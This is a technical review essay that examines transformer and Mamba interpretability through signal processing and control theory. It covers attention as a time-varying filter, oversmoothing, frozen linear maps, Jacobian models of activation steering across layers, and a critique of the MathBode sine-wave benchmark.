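In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) used a gradient-based method called conductance to estimate how much each word position contributes to the next-word prediction through each layer of four transformers. They slid a ten-word window along eight texts, so that nearly every word appeared at every position. Recent words mattered most, and increasingly so in deeper layers. In most of the models, the first or second word in the window also had a small advantage, which faded with depth.

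A transformer computes its prediction from the final layer's vector at the last position, so that vector must contain everything that affects the prediction. Rahimi and colleagues find that all the importance in the final layer falls on the last word. They explain the trend by saying that later positions gather context from earlier ones as the text passes through the layers. A distant word can therefore still affect the prediction after its own position has stopped mattering, which is consistent with the finding that GPT-2's windows get longer with depth.

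The profiles from different texts correlated above 0.99, even when one text was a story with its words in random order. Rahimi and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias comes from the architecture and not the content. But the averaging makes such agreement likely, because any two ten-point curves with a tall peak at the same end will correlate strongly. Sliding the window also spreads sentence boundaries over all ten positions, so the profiles can't show the boundary effects the other tests found.

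## Can attention be analysed as a linear filter?

Word-swap tests treat a transformer as a black box, but the equations of attention are simple enough to examine directly. Each attention layer has several heads that compute their own queries, keys and values, and the layer combines their outputs. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, which is linear in those vectors as long as the weights stay fixed.

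### Holding the weights fixed

Let x_s be the vector that enters a head at position s, V the matrix that turns it into a value, and p_ts the weight that position t gives to position s. In a model that generates text, the head's output is

z_t = p_t1 V x_1 + p_t2 V x_2 + … + p_tt V x_t

If we fix the attention weights at the values they take on one text, superposition holds, and a disturbance at position s changes the output at position t by p_ts V times the disturbance. This response depends on both positions, not only on the distance between them, so the head is a linear time-varying filter over tokens, like a frozen Mamba layer.

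An attention head is a restricted kind of filter because it applies the same matrix V to every earlier token, multiplied by a positive number. An LTI system with vector inputs can have a different matrix for every delay.

### When the weights change too

The weights come from scores. Write a_ts = x_tᵀ A x_s, where A combines the query and key matrices, and let p_ts be e^(a_ts) divided by the sum of such terms over all the positions that t can use. If each input x_s changes by a small amount δx_s, the product rule gives

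δz_t = V Σ_s p_ts δx_s + V Σ_s δp_ts x_s

Raising one score takes weight from the other tokens, so δp_ts = p_ts (δa_ts − Σ_r p_tr δa_tr). Let m_t = Σ_s p_ts x_s be the weighted average of the inputs. Substituting gives

δz_t = V Σ_s p_ts δx_s + V Σ_s p_ts (x_s − m_t) δa_ts

δa_ts = x_tᵀ A δx_s + δx_tᵀ A x_s

The first sum in δz_t is the fixed-weight filter. The second comes from the changing weights and has one part for changes to the keys and another for changes to the query. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives the same three-part formula.

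The second sum can reverse the sign of the response. For example, if the tokens are single numbers, x_1 = −2 and x_2 = 1, and V = A = 1, then the scores at position 2 are −2 and 1. The first token gets a weight of 0.047, and the output is 0.858. With fixed weights, raising x_1 would raise the output at a rate of 0.047. But raising x_1 also increases its weight, which lowers the average because x_1 is far below it. This contributes −0.136 to the rate, so the output falls at a rate of 0.088.

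The second sum vanishes when one token has all the weight, because m_t then equals that token. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) proves that the softmax, which turns scores into weights, is most sensitive when two tokens have half the weight each. Its sensitivity also becomes small when many tokens share the weight evenly, but the second sum need not be small in that case. The query's part of the sum equals V C_t Aᵀ δx_t, where C_t is the weighted covariance of the inputs, and a long, varied text can have a large covariance under even weights. If the inputs can be arbitrarily large, the covariance has no upper limit, so no single number bounds how much a head can amplify a small change.

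### Is softmax attention a low-pass filter?

A low-pass filter keeps slow variation and removes fast variation. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, argue that softmax attention always acts as a low-pass filter. They wanted to explain why the vectors for image patches, which are a vision transformer's tokens, become increasingly alike in deep networks.

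Let P be the matrix of the weights p_ts. Its entries are positive and each row sums to one, so each output is a weighted average of the token values. Averaging leaves a constant sequence unchanged and pulls unequal values together. For example, if each of two tokens has a weight of 0.8 on itself and 0.2 on the other, one pass turns the values 1 and −1 into 0.6 and −0.6, and ten passes reduce them to about 0.006 and −0.006. In general, constant sequences have eigenvalue 1, and by the Perron–Frobenius theorem all other eigenvalues of P are smaller than 1 in magnitude, so repeated passes converge to a constant sequence.

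This result is weaker than the name "low-pass" suggests. Wang and colleagues call a map low-pass if the non-constant part of the signal shrinks towards zero relative to the constant part as the map is applied repeatedly, so every frequency above zero counts as high. Consider a head that gives 99% of its weight to the previous token and spreads the rest evenly, treating the last token as the one before the first. An engineer would call this head a delay, but it meets the definition. After 12 passes, the signal still has 89% of the input's variation at every nonzero frequency.

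A single pass can even create fast variation. Suppose the first of 100 tokens has the value 1 and the others 0. If the odd positions give nearly all their weight to the first token and the even positions to themselves, the output nearly alternates between 1 and 0, which is the fastest possible variation. The non-constant part has grown about fivefold. Wang and colleagues prove that one pass can multiply this part by at most √n times the norm of V, where n is the number of tokens. For 100 tokens, their bound guarantees shrinkage regardless of the attention weights only if the norm of V is below 0.1.

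The theorem also assumes that every weight is positive, but a model that generates text gives later tokens a weight of zero. A similar result still holds. The first token can give weight only to itself, so repeated passes pull every position towards that token's value.

Real transformers add each layer's output to its input through a skip connection, and this changes the conclusion. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, analyse a stack that uses the same weights at every layer. If λ is an eigenvalue of P and η is an eigenvalue of the combined value and output matrices, each layer multiplies the matching component by 1 + ηλ. The constant sequence has λ = 1. Compare it with a component that has λ = 0.6:

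| η | Constant, per layer | Other component, per layer | Change in their ratio after ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | the other component falls to 0.24 of its relative size |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | the other component grows 29-fold relative to the constant |

With a negative η, the layer subtracts an average from each token, which sharpens the differences between tokens. Without the skip connection, the factor is ηλ, and the constant component always dominates.

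Wang and colleagues argued that skip connections and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, only slow the loss of variation because they amplify its fast and slow parts alike. But their calculations give upper limits on the variation, and a limit above 1 doesn't show that the variation shrinks. A feed-forward layer leaves a constant sequence constant, but it can enlarge the differences between tokens and, because it is nonlinear, produce frequencies that its input lacks.

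Trained models differ in how their smoothness changes with depth. Dovonon and colleagues found that four vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, became smoother, while a small one trained on the CIFAR photographs became less smooth and a BERT language model alternated between the two. Smoothing seems to reduce the accuracy of vision transformers, since Wang and colleagues raised it by up to 1.1 percentage points by letting training amplify the non-constant part. So attention alone tends to act as a low-pass filter, but the rest of the network can strengthen or reverse this tendency.

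### Fourier transforms of attention matrices

To plot an attention matrix against frequency, Wang and colleagues calculate

Λ = F P F⁻¹

where F is the discrete Fourier transform, the matrix that converts a sequence into its frequency components. The entry of Λ in row i and column k gives how much of input frequency k comes out at frequency i. For an LTI filter on a sequence that wraps around from end to start, Λ is diagonal, and its diagonal is the frequency response. For an ordinary attention matrix, the off-diagonal entries are not zero, because a time-varying filter turns one frequency into several. Wang and colleagues plot the length of each row, which combines everything that arrives at one output frequency from all the input frequencies.

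A simple head shows how misleading this plot can be. Each odd position copies its own token and each even position copies the token before it, so the inputs x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4 become x_1, x_1, x_3, x_3. The alternating input +1, −1, +1, −1 becomes +1, +1, +1, +1. A wave with a period of 8 tokens comes out as two waves, one with the same period and 0.92 of the original amplitude, and one with a period of about 2.7 tokens and 0.38 of the original amplitude.

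This head has a gain of 1 for a constant input, and it turns the fastest alternation into a constant at full strength. The length of the row for frequency ω is √2 |cos(ω/2)|, which misleadingly resembles the gain of a low-pass filter because it falls smoothly from 1.41 for a constant input to zero at the fastest alternation.

Shin, Kim and Park (2026) apply the same procedure to Mamba-2 in *Graph Signal Processing Meets Mamba2*. A Mamba-2 head also has a token-mixing matrix, whose entries are the responses g(t, s) for one text. Most of the heads they examined had smooth, low-pass curves, and many were nearly duplicates. The softmax argument can't explain the low-pass curves, because Mamba-2's weights can be negative and needn't sum to one. Slow decay, which also makes the 0.9 system favour low frequencies, is a likelier cause.

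The same caution applies to these curves, which have an extra source of blur because the Fourier transform treats the end of a text as joined to its beginning. Even an LTI layer that starts from a zero state therefore has some off-diagonal entries. Shin and colleagues have better evidence of redundancy from other tests. They compared the heads' outputs directly and found many similar pairs. They also trained a model that chose 16 of 32 heads for each token. With 218 million parameters instead of 370 million, it averaged 42.9% on eight language tasks, against 41.6% for Mamba-2.

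### One head and an oscillator

In December 2025, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, tested a consequence of the positive weights. A sampled sine wave obeys

x_(t+1) = 2cos(θ) x_t − x_(t−1)

where θ is the angle by which the wave advances per sample. Give a single head the last two samples and remove its skip connection. If the tokens are single numbers, it can predict only

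w [p x_t + (1 − p) x_(t−1)]

where p lies between 0 and 1 and w is a single number that combines the value and output weights. Both coefficients have the sign of w. At θ = 120° the wave needs the coefficients −1 and −1, which w = −2 and p = ½ supply. At θ = 60° it needs 1 and −1, which no choice of w and p can supply.

Letting p vary with the input doesn't help. At 60°, the samples 1 and 0.5 must lead to −0.5, so w has to be negative. Later in the same cycle, −0.5 and −1 must also lead to −0.5, so w has to be positive.

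Duthé and colleagues simulated a weight on a spring with light friction, recorded 25 times per second. With a stiff spring, the weight vibrated at 7.12 cycles per second, and the coefficients were about −0.44 and −0.98. The trained head reproduced the motion. They also calculated a frequency response by treating the learned coefficients as fixed, and it peaked at the right frequency. With a softer spring, the weight vibrated at 3.56 cycles per second, and the first coefficient became positive, at about 1.24. The head's predictions still oscillated, but the frequency response no longer had the peak. This case had about seven samples per cycle instead of three and a half, which would normally make it easier.

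This limit applies to one isolated head. Duthé and colleagues found that two heads could reproduce the second vibration, because their output weights could have opposite signs. Restoring the skip connection would in principle also work. At 60°, the model could take 2x_t from the skip connection and have the head subtract x_t + x_(t−1), leaving x_t − x_(t−1).

The number of past samples also matters. Two weights joined by springs have four state variables, two positions and two velocities. When the model saw only one weight's position, it found both vibration frequencies from four samples but not from three. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) had earlier reported evidence that transformers trained on oscillators compute with a matrix exponential, the standard way to advance a linear system's state by one time step.

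Maitra (2026), in *Momentum Attention*, puts a subtraction inside the head. Before calculating the scores, the model replaces each query q_t by

q_t + γ(q_t − q_(t−1)) = (1 + γ)q_t − γq_(t−1)

and treats the keys in the same way. With a fixed γ this step is LTI, and its transfer function is exactly H(z) = (1 + γ) − γz⁻¹. The gain is 1 for a constant and 1 + 2γ for the fastest alternation.

The formula covers only that step. The queries and keys then enter the softmax, and the values never pass through the filter. Maitra extends the analysis to the whole head by holding the keys and values fixed and making a small change to the queries. The result is linear, but it multiplies the change at each position by a different matrix, so a sine wave in the queries may not come out as a sine wave. Maitra reports a correlation of 0.94 between a trained head's measured response and the predicted curve,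 but two rising curves can correlate that strongly even if the head also produces other frequencies.

### Rebuilding a language model's output exactly

Fixing the attention weights makes one head linear. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, extends this to complete transformers by holding three things at their values for one text:

- the attention weights;
- the number by which each normalization step divides a vector to control its size;
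- the gates in the feed-forward layers, which scale each unit's signal.

What remains is a chain of matrix multiplications and additions, as long as the layers add no constant terms. Golden gets the combined result by calculating a Jacobian while telling the software to treat the three frozen factors as constants. This produces one matrix J_i for each input token, and the model's final vector is

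y = J_1 x_1 + J_2 x_2 + … + J_n x_n

where x_i is the embedding of token i. In double-precision arithmetic, the sum matched the real output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ for models with up to 14 billion parameters. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), included a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ at single precision.

The ordinary Jacobian fails this test badly, and normalization alone can cause the failure. Stretching a vector doesn't change its normalized version, except slightly through a tiny constant in the divisor. The ordinary Jacobian of normalization therefore sends the vector almost to zero, although the normalized output is not zero.

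The tiny error confirms that the software works, but it isn't a discovery about language models, because any calculation that multiplies its input by an input-dependent matrix passes the same test. The structure of the matrices could be informative, and Golden studied it through their singular vectors. Each matrix J_i has a set of perpendicular input directions, a matching set of output directions, and singular values that give the amplification from each input direction to its matching output direction.

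A few directions dominated. Golden measured this by the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. It equals 1 when only one direction contributes. Over 100 short phrases, its average for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama predicted "most". Its strongest output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "first", and its strongest input directions to words such as "bridge" and "Marin". In Qwen 3 14B, the layers' output directions became readable only from about layer 25.

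A large singular value contributes little if the token's embedding has only a small component along its input direction. The matrices depend on what the analyst freezes. Llama's feed-forward layers multiply two signals that both depend on the input, and Golden freezes one of them. Freezing the other signal instead, along with the nonlinear part of the one Golden freezes, would reproduce the output just as exactly but with different matrices and singular vectors.

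In a pilot test, Golden took a matrix calculated for "The Golden Gate" and used it to alter a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B while it processed different text. The model continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The published examples include no comparison with adding a fixed bridge-related vector, an older technique, so they don't show that the matrix was needed.

A linear map that reproduces an output exactly may not predict how that output responds to a change in the input. One common feed-forward function is x × sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. At x = 1 the sigmoid is 0.73. Freezing the sigmoid at that value gives the linear map 0.73x, which reproduces the output exactly at x = 1. The function's slope there is 0.93, because raising x also raises the sigmoid. If x increases to 1.1, the frozen map predicts a rise of 0.073, but the real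 rise is 0.094. At x = −2, the frozen factor is 0.12 and the slope is −0.09, so the frozen map predicts a change in the wrong direction.

Golden acknowledges that the matrices are accurate only at the exact input and can be very different a short distance away, but says this matters less for language because a model receives only embeddings of actual tokens, never the points between them. But this means the smallest possible edit is a whole token, which is a large change, and the matrices must be recalculated after it.

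## Can a transformer's layers be treated as steps in time?

Jacobians predict the effect of small changes better than Golden's frozen linear maps, and several research groups have used them to follow such changes from layer to layer. These groups treat the last token's hidden vector as the state, each layer as one time step, and a vector that the experimenter adds at some layer as the input. Adding a vector to alter the model's behaviour is called activation steering.

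Let x_k be the last token's vector before layer k. If the experimenter adds an amount u_k of a direction v_k there, the next state is

x_(k+1) = f_k(x_k + u_k v_k)

and a small disturbance follows

δx_(k+1) = A_k (δx_k + u_k v_k)

where A_k is the layer's Jacobian. This is an LTV system with depth in place of position in the text.

The function f_k also depends on the other tokens in the prompt, which the method holds fixed. This loses no accuracy when the injection is at the last token. In a model that generates text, no token affects an earlier one, as Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) note in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, so the injection leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. But the method doesn't cover injections at earlier tokens, and it stops before the model generates new tokens.

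Because each layer has different weights, a transformer has no time constants or Bode plot across its layers. The impulse response reduces to a gain for each layer, which is the change in some final score per unit injected just before that layer. Suppose the state were a single number and three layers multiplied it by 2, 0.5 and 3. An injection before the first layer would have a gain of 3, before the second 1.5, and before the third 3. The gain depends on every layer after the injection, so it can fall and rise again with depth.

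### A small linear model of GPT-2

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tried to predict these gains in three GPT-2 models. They used ten tasks with two classes each, such as toxic and harmless comments:

1. At each layer, they subtracted the average last-token vector of one class from that of the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the concept direction v_k.
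2. On a second set of prompts, they calculated how each layer's Jacobian acts on chosen directions. They used automatic differentiation where it worked and finite differences elsewhere, nudging the state slightly both ways and dividing the change in the layer's output by the size of the nudge.
3. They kept 32 directions per layer. The first is v_k, and the other 31 come from pushing injections forward through average Jacobians, so they cover directions that injections actually reach. If these directions are the columns of P_k, the reduced Jacobian is P_(k+1)ᵀ A_k P_k.
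4. They multiplied the reduced Jacobians from layer k to the end to predict the gain of an injection at layer k. The score was the final vector's component along the last concept direction.
5. On a third set of prompts, they added 0.1 v_k and then −0.1 v_k in the full model, and divided the difference between the two scores by 0.2.

They then correlated the predicted and measured gains across layers:

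| Model | Layers | Size of state | Mean rank correlation | Mean linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 768 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 24 | 1,024 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 36 | 1,280 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

In GPT-2-large, the rank correlation was at least 0.99 on every task shown, even though some curves rose almost steadily towards the last layers and others had a broad plateau in the middle and later layers. Because the test used the full model and new prompts, this is good evidence that the small model predicts where an injection has the most effect. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because doubling every predicted gain would not change the rank correlation.

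### Are larger models really simpler?

Nettasinghe and Joseph conclude that small linear models describe transformers better as transformers grow. They tested only three models, all GPT-2 models from 2019, and did not include the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Nearly all the improvement comes from the middle model to the largest of the three. The trend is also clearer in the average across tasks than in individual tasks, some of which were already easy to predict in the smaller models.

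The test can't show that larger models are more linear. For a small enough injection, the chain rule gives the exact gain in a smooth network of any size. The errors in the smaller models must therefore come from keeping only 32 directions, differences between the two sets of prompts, or injections that were too large. Repeating the test with all the directions would show how much the reduction to 32 matters.

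It is also less surprising than it seems that a few directions are enough, because each task has a single score, read only after the last layer. Let a_k be the gradient of that score with respect to x_k. A small disturbance δx_k changes the score by a_k·δx_k, so this number captures everything about the disturbance that affects the score. It stays the same from layer to layer until another injection adds to it. For any one prompt, an exact linear model therefore needs only one number as its state, and a single backward pass gives the gain at every layer. A harder test would use one small model to predict the whole final vector, or many unrelated scores.

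### Controllability and observability across layers

In control theory, the Gramians P and Q of balanced truncation measure controllability (how easily inputs reach a direction) and observability (how strongly it affects the output). For injections at successive layers, they follow from

P_(k+1) = A_k (P_k + v_k v_kᵀ) A_kᵀ

Q_k = A_kᵀ Q_(k+1) A_k

P_k no longer stands for the 32 chosen directions here. With a single final score, Q_k equals a_k a_kᵀ, so only one direction at each layer is observable. Nettasinghe and Joseph needed more than one direction because they chose most of their 32 for controllability.

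Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applies the same ideas to two feedforward networks, with four and six hidden units. Moon puts the units of all layers into one state, instead of taking one step per layer, and sets the state matrix A to zero, which removes the dynamics across depth. Units in the first layer then have an observability of zero, even though they affect the output through the second layer.

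The smaller network has one input and one output, and its only nonzero Hankel singular value, 0.288, is the size of the output's derivative with respect to the input. Moon also ranks the units by importance, but in this network the ranking depends only on how strongly the input drives each unit, so a unit with no effect on the output could rank first.

For the larger network, Moon reports that the first unit's controllability falls from 0.470 to 0.110 at an input that saturates the units. The printed weights give about 0.002 instead. Moon calculated Jacobians but did not disturb the networks or remove any units, so the rankings remain untested.

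### Dividing an injection among layers

The gains can also be used to plan an injection at several layers at once. Nettasinghe and Joseph define its energy as the sum of the squared amounts, u_1² + … + u_n². If the gains are h_1 to h_n, the cheapest way to change the score by Δ is to inject at each layer in proportion to its gain:

u_k = Δ h_k / (h_1² + … + h_n²)

With gains of 1, 2 and 3 and a target of 6, the best amounts to inject are 0.43, 0.86 and 1.29, which takes an energy of 2.57. Injecting equally at all three layers takes 3, and injecting only at the last layer takes 4.

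Each injection plan was scaled until the full GPT-2-large model reached the target. Injecting equally at every layer often took two to five times as much energy as the planned injection, and injecting only at the last layer often took at least ten times as much.

In a linear system, the energy of equal injection divided by that of the best plan equals the mean of the squared gains divided by the square of the mean gain. A ratio between two and five means that the gains' standard deviation is one to two times their mean, so the choice of layers matters a good deal. The comparison with a single layer is less informative, because energy depends on the squares of the injected amounts, which favors spreading the injection across layers. If all 36 layers had the same gain, using one would take 36 times as much energy as using them all equally.

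This measure of energy also counts a unit added at an early layer the same as a unit added at a late one. Aubry and colleagues found that hidden vectors in most of their models grow roughly exponentially with depth, so the same injection is larger relative to the hidden vector at an early layer. The planned injection was also designed to change the concept score rather than the text the model writes, so it is unclear whether it steers that text any better.

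### How large can an injection be?

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, tested when linear predictions fail in GPT-2 models. They studied activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an internal vector with one from another run to see how the output changes. They added vectors of different sizes at chosen layers and tokens. For the prompt "The capital of Spain is", they measured how much higher the model scored "Madrid" than "London" before converting the scores to probabilities.

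At the last token in layer 7, the response mostly stayed within 20% of a straight line over the plotted range. The error from adding the separate effects of two injections was also mostly below 20%. Results varied at other sites, and the response was strongly nonlinear at one of the four sites shown in detail. The range of injection sizes that counts as small therefore has to be measured at each site.

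They also tested full-sized differences between real prompts. For 20 pairs of countries, they took the difference between the last-token vectors of two prompts, such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is", and added it to the run on the first prompt. The gradient predicted the change in the full model's preference well. However, they tested this after layer 10 of GPT-2 small, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11, so only one layer remained in which nonlinearity could make the prediction less accurate.

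The patch had little effect in early layers and a much larger one near the end of the network. Both prompts end in "is", so their last-token vectors start out the same and differ only once attention has brought in information about the country. The patch therefore injects almost nothing in the early layers, and its small effect there doesn't mean that those layers are insensitive. Scaling every direction to length 1, as Nettasinghe and Joseph did, avoids this problem but gives a full-sized injection even where the model's own vectors hardly differ.

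### Can one set of Jacobians serve every prompt?

A linear model of depth is more useful if it doesn't have to be rebuilt for each prompt. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) calculated 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, using different prompts, and compared their strongest output directions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in between. Even for prompts about the same topic, it was only about 0.5 in the middle layers.

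They nevertheless used one set of Jacobians to design a controller. At each layer, it measures the last token's component along a concept direction and adds a correction that depends on the distance from a target. The next table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, with a simpler controller that aims for the same targets but does not use Jacobians:

| Model | No steering | Simpler controller | Controller with Jacobians |
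|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% |

The Jacobians seem to help, though hardly at all in the largest of these models. In the other three, the controller that used them also produced text with higher perplexity, so part of its advantage may come from steering more strongly. These tests use full, fairly recent models, but they measure steering and not the accuracy of the linear predictions. A controller that measures its error at every layer can correct for errors in those predictions.

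Skifstad and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the distance between the steered vectors and their intended path, and the measured distances in Gemma-2-2B stayed below it. This is a weak test because they estimated the limit's constants from the linearization errors in runs of the same kind.

### Do successive layers act alike?

If every layer stretched the same directions by the same amounts, depth would behave like time in an LTI system. Aubry and colleagues work out this ideal case. When each layer adds s times the state's component along some direction, one layer multiplies that component by 1 + s, and l layers multiply it by (1 + s)^l.

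The researchers calculated the Jacobian of what each layer adds to the state in more than 30 language models. The Jacobians' strongest directions partly lined up across layers, and increasingly so during training. Models with stronger alignment also did better on benchmarks, with an R² of 0.8. But the researchers did not inject a signal or use the ideal case to predict a response, so it is unknown how closely any model follows that case.

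Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, found almost no alignment between neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B. This result and that of Aubry and colleagues can both be right, because they compare different directions. Aubry and colleagues compared the layers' output directions with each other, and their input directions with each other. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the directions one layer writes most strongly with those the next layer responds to most strongly, and their Jacobians included the skip connection. They also gave each layer only the last token's vector, so attention had no other tokens to draw on, and their Jacobians differ from those of the model reading a whole prompt.

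The product of all 32 layers' Jacobians concentrated its amplification in a few directions. Its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share most of the amplification, was 6.7 out of 4,096, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. Training seems to produce this concentration, since OLMo 3 7B's effective rank was about 326 before training and 42 after it. A low effective rank doesn't mean that disturbances along the other directions disappear.

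The eigenvalues don't explain why disturbances concentrate in a few directions. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of each Llama Jacobian and kept its eigenvalues, the effective rank of the product rose from 7.1 to 45.4. As in recurrent networks, much of the stretching doesn't show up in the eigenvalues. All these disturbances passed through a chain of matrices, not the running model, so the few dominant directions have yet to be checked in the model itself.

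*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) describes the paths that hidden vectors follow through the layers. It reports curved paths with attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, and single units that trace unstable periodic orbits. These findings concern the shape of the paths and do not predict how an output responds to an injection. The word "attractor" needs care here, because a state that one layer leaves unchanged may still change in the next.

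### From layers back to tokens

A gain curve shows at which layers an injection most affects a chosen score. The best layer varies with the task, so always steering at the last layer is a poor rule. A high gain at layer 20 means that the layers from 20 onwards carry the injected direction through to the score, not that the model stores the concept there. A different direction or score could have a different best layer.

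The curve also doesn't measure how many tokens the model's memory lasts. An injection at the last token changes the keys and values that later layers compute at that position, and tokens generated afterwards can attend to them. The linear model ends at the last token's final vector, so it leaves out any effect on later tokens. Two models could therefore have the same gain curve even if later tokens relied on the disturbed position for hundreds of words in one model and never attended to it in the other.

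Measuring memory requires disturbing the model at one token and measuring the effect at later ones. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez did this for two prompts, injecting a vector at many layers and positions and recording the change at all later layers and tokens. The change was largest at the disturbed token and weaker at later tokens. In a prompt that repeated the same facts, it also rose and fell with the same period as the repetition. They show the average size of the change but do not fit a decay rate to it.

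## What does a sine-wave test of a language model measure?

In *MathBode*, Wang (2025) gives language models arithmetic problems in which one number varies as a sine wave from prompt to prompt. The results, plotted as gain and phase against frequency, look like Bode plots. Wang concludes that most of the models are low-pass and that their lag grows with frequency. In engineering tests, "low-pass" and "lag" describe a system with memory, so we need to know whether the models had access to earlier prompts when they answered each one.

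### A sweep of 64 problems

MathBode has five families of problems: a linear equation, a pair of linear equations, compound interest, similar triangles, and the ratio p/(p + k), which levels off as p grows. Each sweep has 64 prompts that differ only in one number:

p_t = p_0 + ε sin(2πft/64 + φ_0)

Here t is the prompt's position in the sweep, f is the frequency (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 cycles per sweep), and φ_0 is the starting phase (0, 120 or 240 degrees). In one sweep, the model has to solve 4x + 3 = 27, with the 4 replaced by values between 3.9 and 4.1.

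The model runs at temperature 0, which means that it always picks the likeliest next token. Wang then fits this curve, called the first harmonic, to the 64 answers:

a sin(2πft/64) + b cos(2πft/64) + c

A second fit does the same for the exact answers. The gain is the amplitude of the model's curve divided by that of the exact curve, and the phase error is the shift between the two. A perfect solver has a gain of 1 and a phase error of zero.

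Gain can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in accuracy. A model that answered 6 to every equation in the example would always be within 3% of the right answer, but its gain would be zero.

### The scores

Wang combines gain and phase errors at 4 and 8 cycles into a score between 0 and 1. The table also gives the average distance of the gain from 1, and the average size of the phase error, at those frequencies:

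| Model | Overall score | Gain error, compound interest | Gain error, pairs of equations | Phase error, pairs of equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.834 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 26.4° |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.782 | 0.32 | 1.45 | 2.6° |
| GPT-4o | 0.778 | 6.82 | 0.31 | 7.4° |
| Llama 4 | 0.644 | 6.51 | 4.71 | 4.5° |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.360 | 8.42 | 0.62 | 42.4° |

Newer models have superseded all five, so these scores say little about current systems.

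The overall score is the mean of the five family scores, and DeepSeek leads only because of the compound interest family. Without that family, DeepSeek would score 0.831, behind Qwen3 at 0.861 and GPT-4o at 0.848.

The wording of the compound-interest prompts may have caused some of the errors. One prompt asks for "the compound interest" on $100 at 8% for six years, but the answer counted as correct is the final balance, 158.69, rather than the interest, 58.69. A model that always gave the interest would score no worse, because the constant c makes up for the missing $100. But if a model gave the interest at the lowest rate in the sweep and the balance everywhere else, that one inconsistency would raise the gain at 8 cycles to about 9, because the correct answers vary by only about $3 either way. The published scores don't show whether any model did this.

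The low-pass description fits the averages only loosely. On single linear equations, three of the five models had average gain errors below 0.01 at 4 and 8 cycles. A gain can't be more than 1 below its correct value, so an average gain error of 6.8 on compound interest means that in some sweeps the answers swung nearly eight times as far as they should have. Only four of the 25 average phase errors, one for each model and family, exceeded 5 degrees.

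### Each prompt starts afresh

In an engineer's sine-wave test, the system carries its state from one step to the next. The published MathBode prompts are separate questions that contain no earlier questions or answers, and the dataset card for Cognitive Metrology Lab's *MathBode-LinearSystem* describes each as the complete text for the model. The model can use earlier tokens within a prompt, but it carries no state from one prompt to the next. An experimenter could therefore send the 64 prompts in any order, put the answers back in sequence and get the same gain and phase.

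As long as the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, its answer is therefore a function of the current number alone, F(p_t). Engineers call such a system memoryless.

With a start phase of zero, a memoryless system cannot lag. The wave passes through each value between its extremes once on the way up and once on the way down. The model gives the same answer both times, but the cosine has opposite signs, so the two contributions to b cancel. The extremes contribute nothing because the cosine is zero there. Both the model's curve and the exact curve therefore have b = 0. The phase error can only be 0 degrees if the model's answers move in the right direction or 180 degrees if they move in the wrong one.

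We can also get the gain by plotting the answers against p and fitting a straight line by least squares. The slope of that line times ε is a, so the gain is the size of the model's slope divided by the size of the exact slope. This makes the gain a best linear approximation that doesn't involve time.

Frequency still affects the gain, because it changes which values of p appear and how often. At 16 cycles, the sweep contains only the middle value and the two extremes, each many times over. Suppose a model solves every equation in the example correctly except 4.1x + 3 = 27, where it answers 6 instead of 5.854:

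| Cycles per sweep | Distinct values of p | Times 4.1 appears | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 3 | 16 | 0.51 |

One wrong answer produced what looks like the curve of a low-pass filter. If the model had answered 5.707 instead, the gain would have risen with frequency, reaching 1.49 at 16 cycles.

### What the other start phases change

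With a start phase of 120 or 240 degrees, the sine wave takes different values as it rises than as it falls. A sweep then has 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 distinct values, depending on the frequency. An error on the way up no longer has a matching error on the way down, so b can be nonzero and the phase error can take intermediate values.

For example, suppose there are 16 cycles, the start phase is 120 degrees, and the exact answer rises in proportion to p. The model answers three of the four distinct questions correctly, but for the largest p it gives the answer that is correct for the middle of the range. Its fitted curve is 19 degrees ahead of the exact one. With a start phase of 240 degrees, the same mistake puts it 19 degrees behind.

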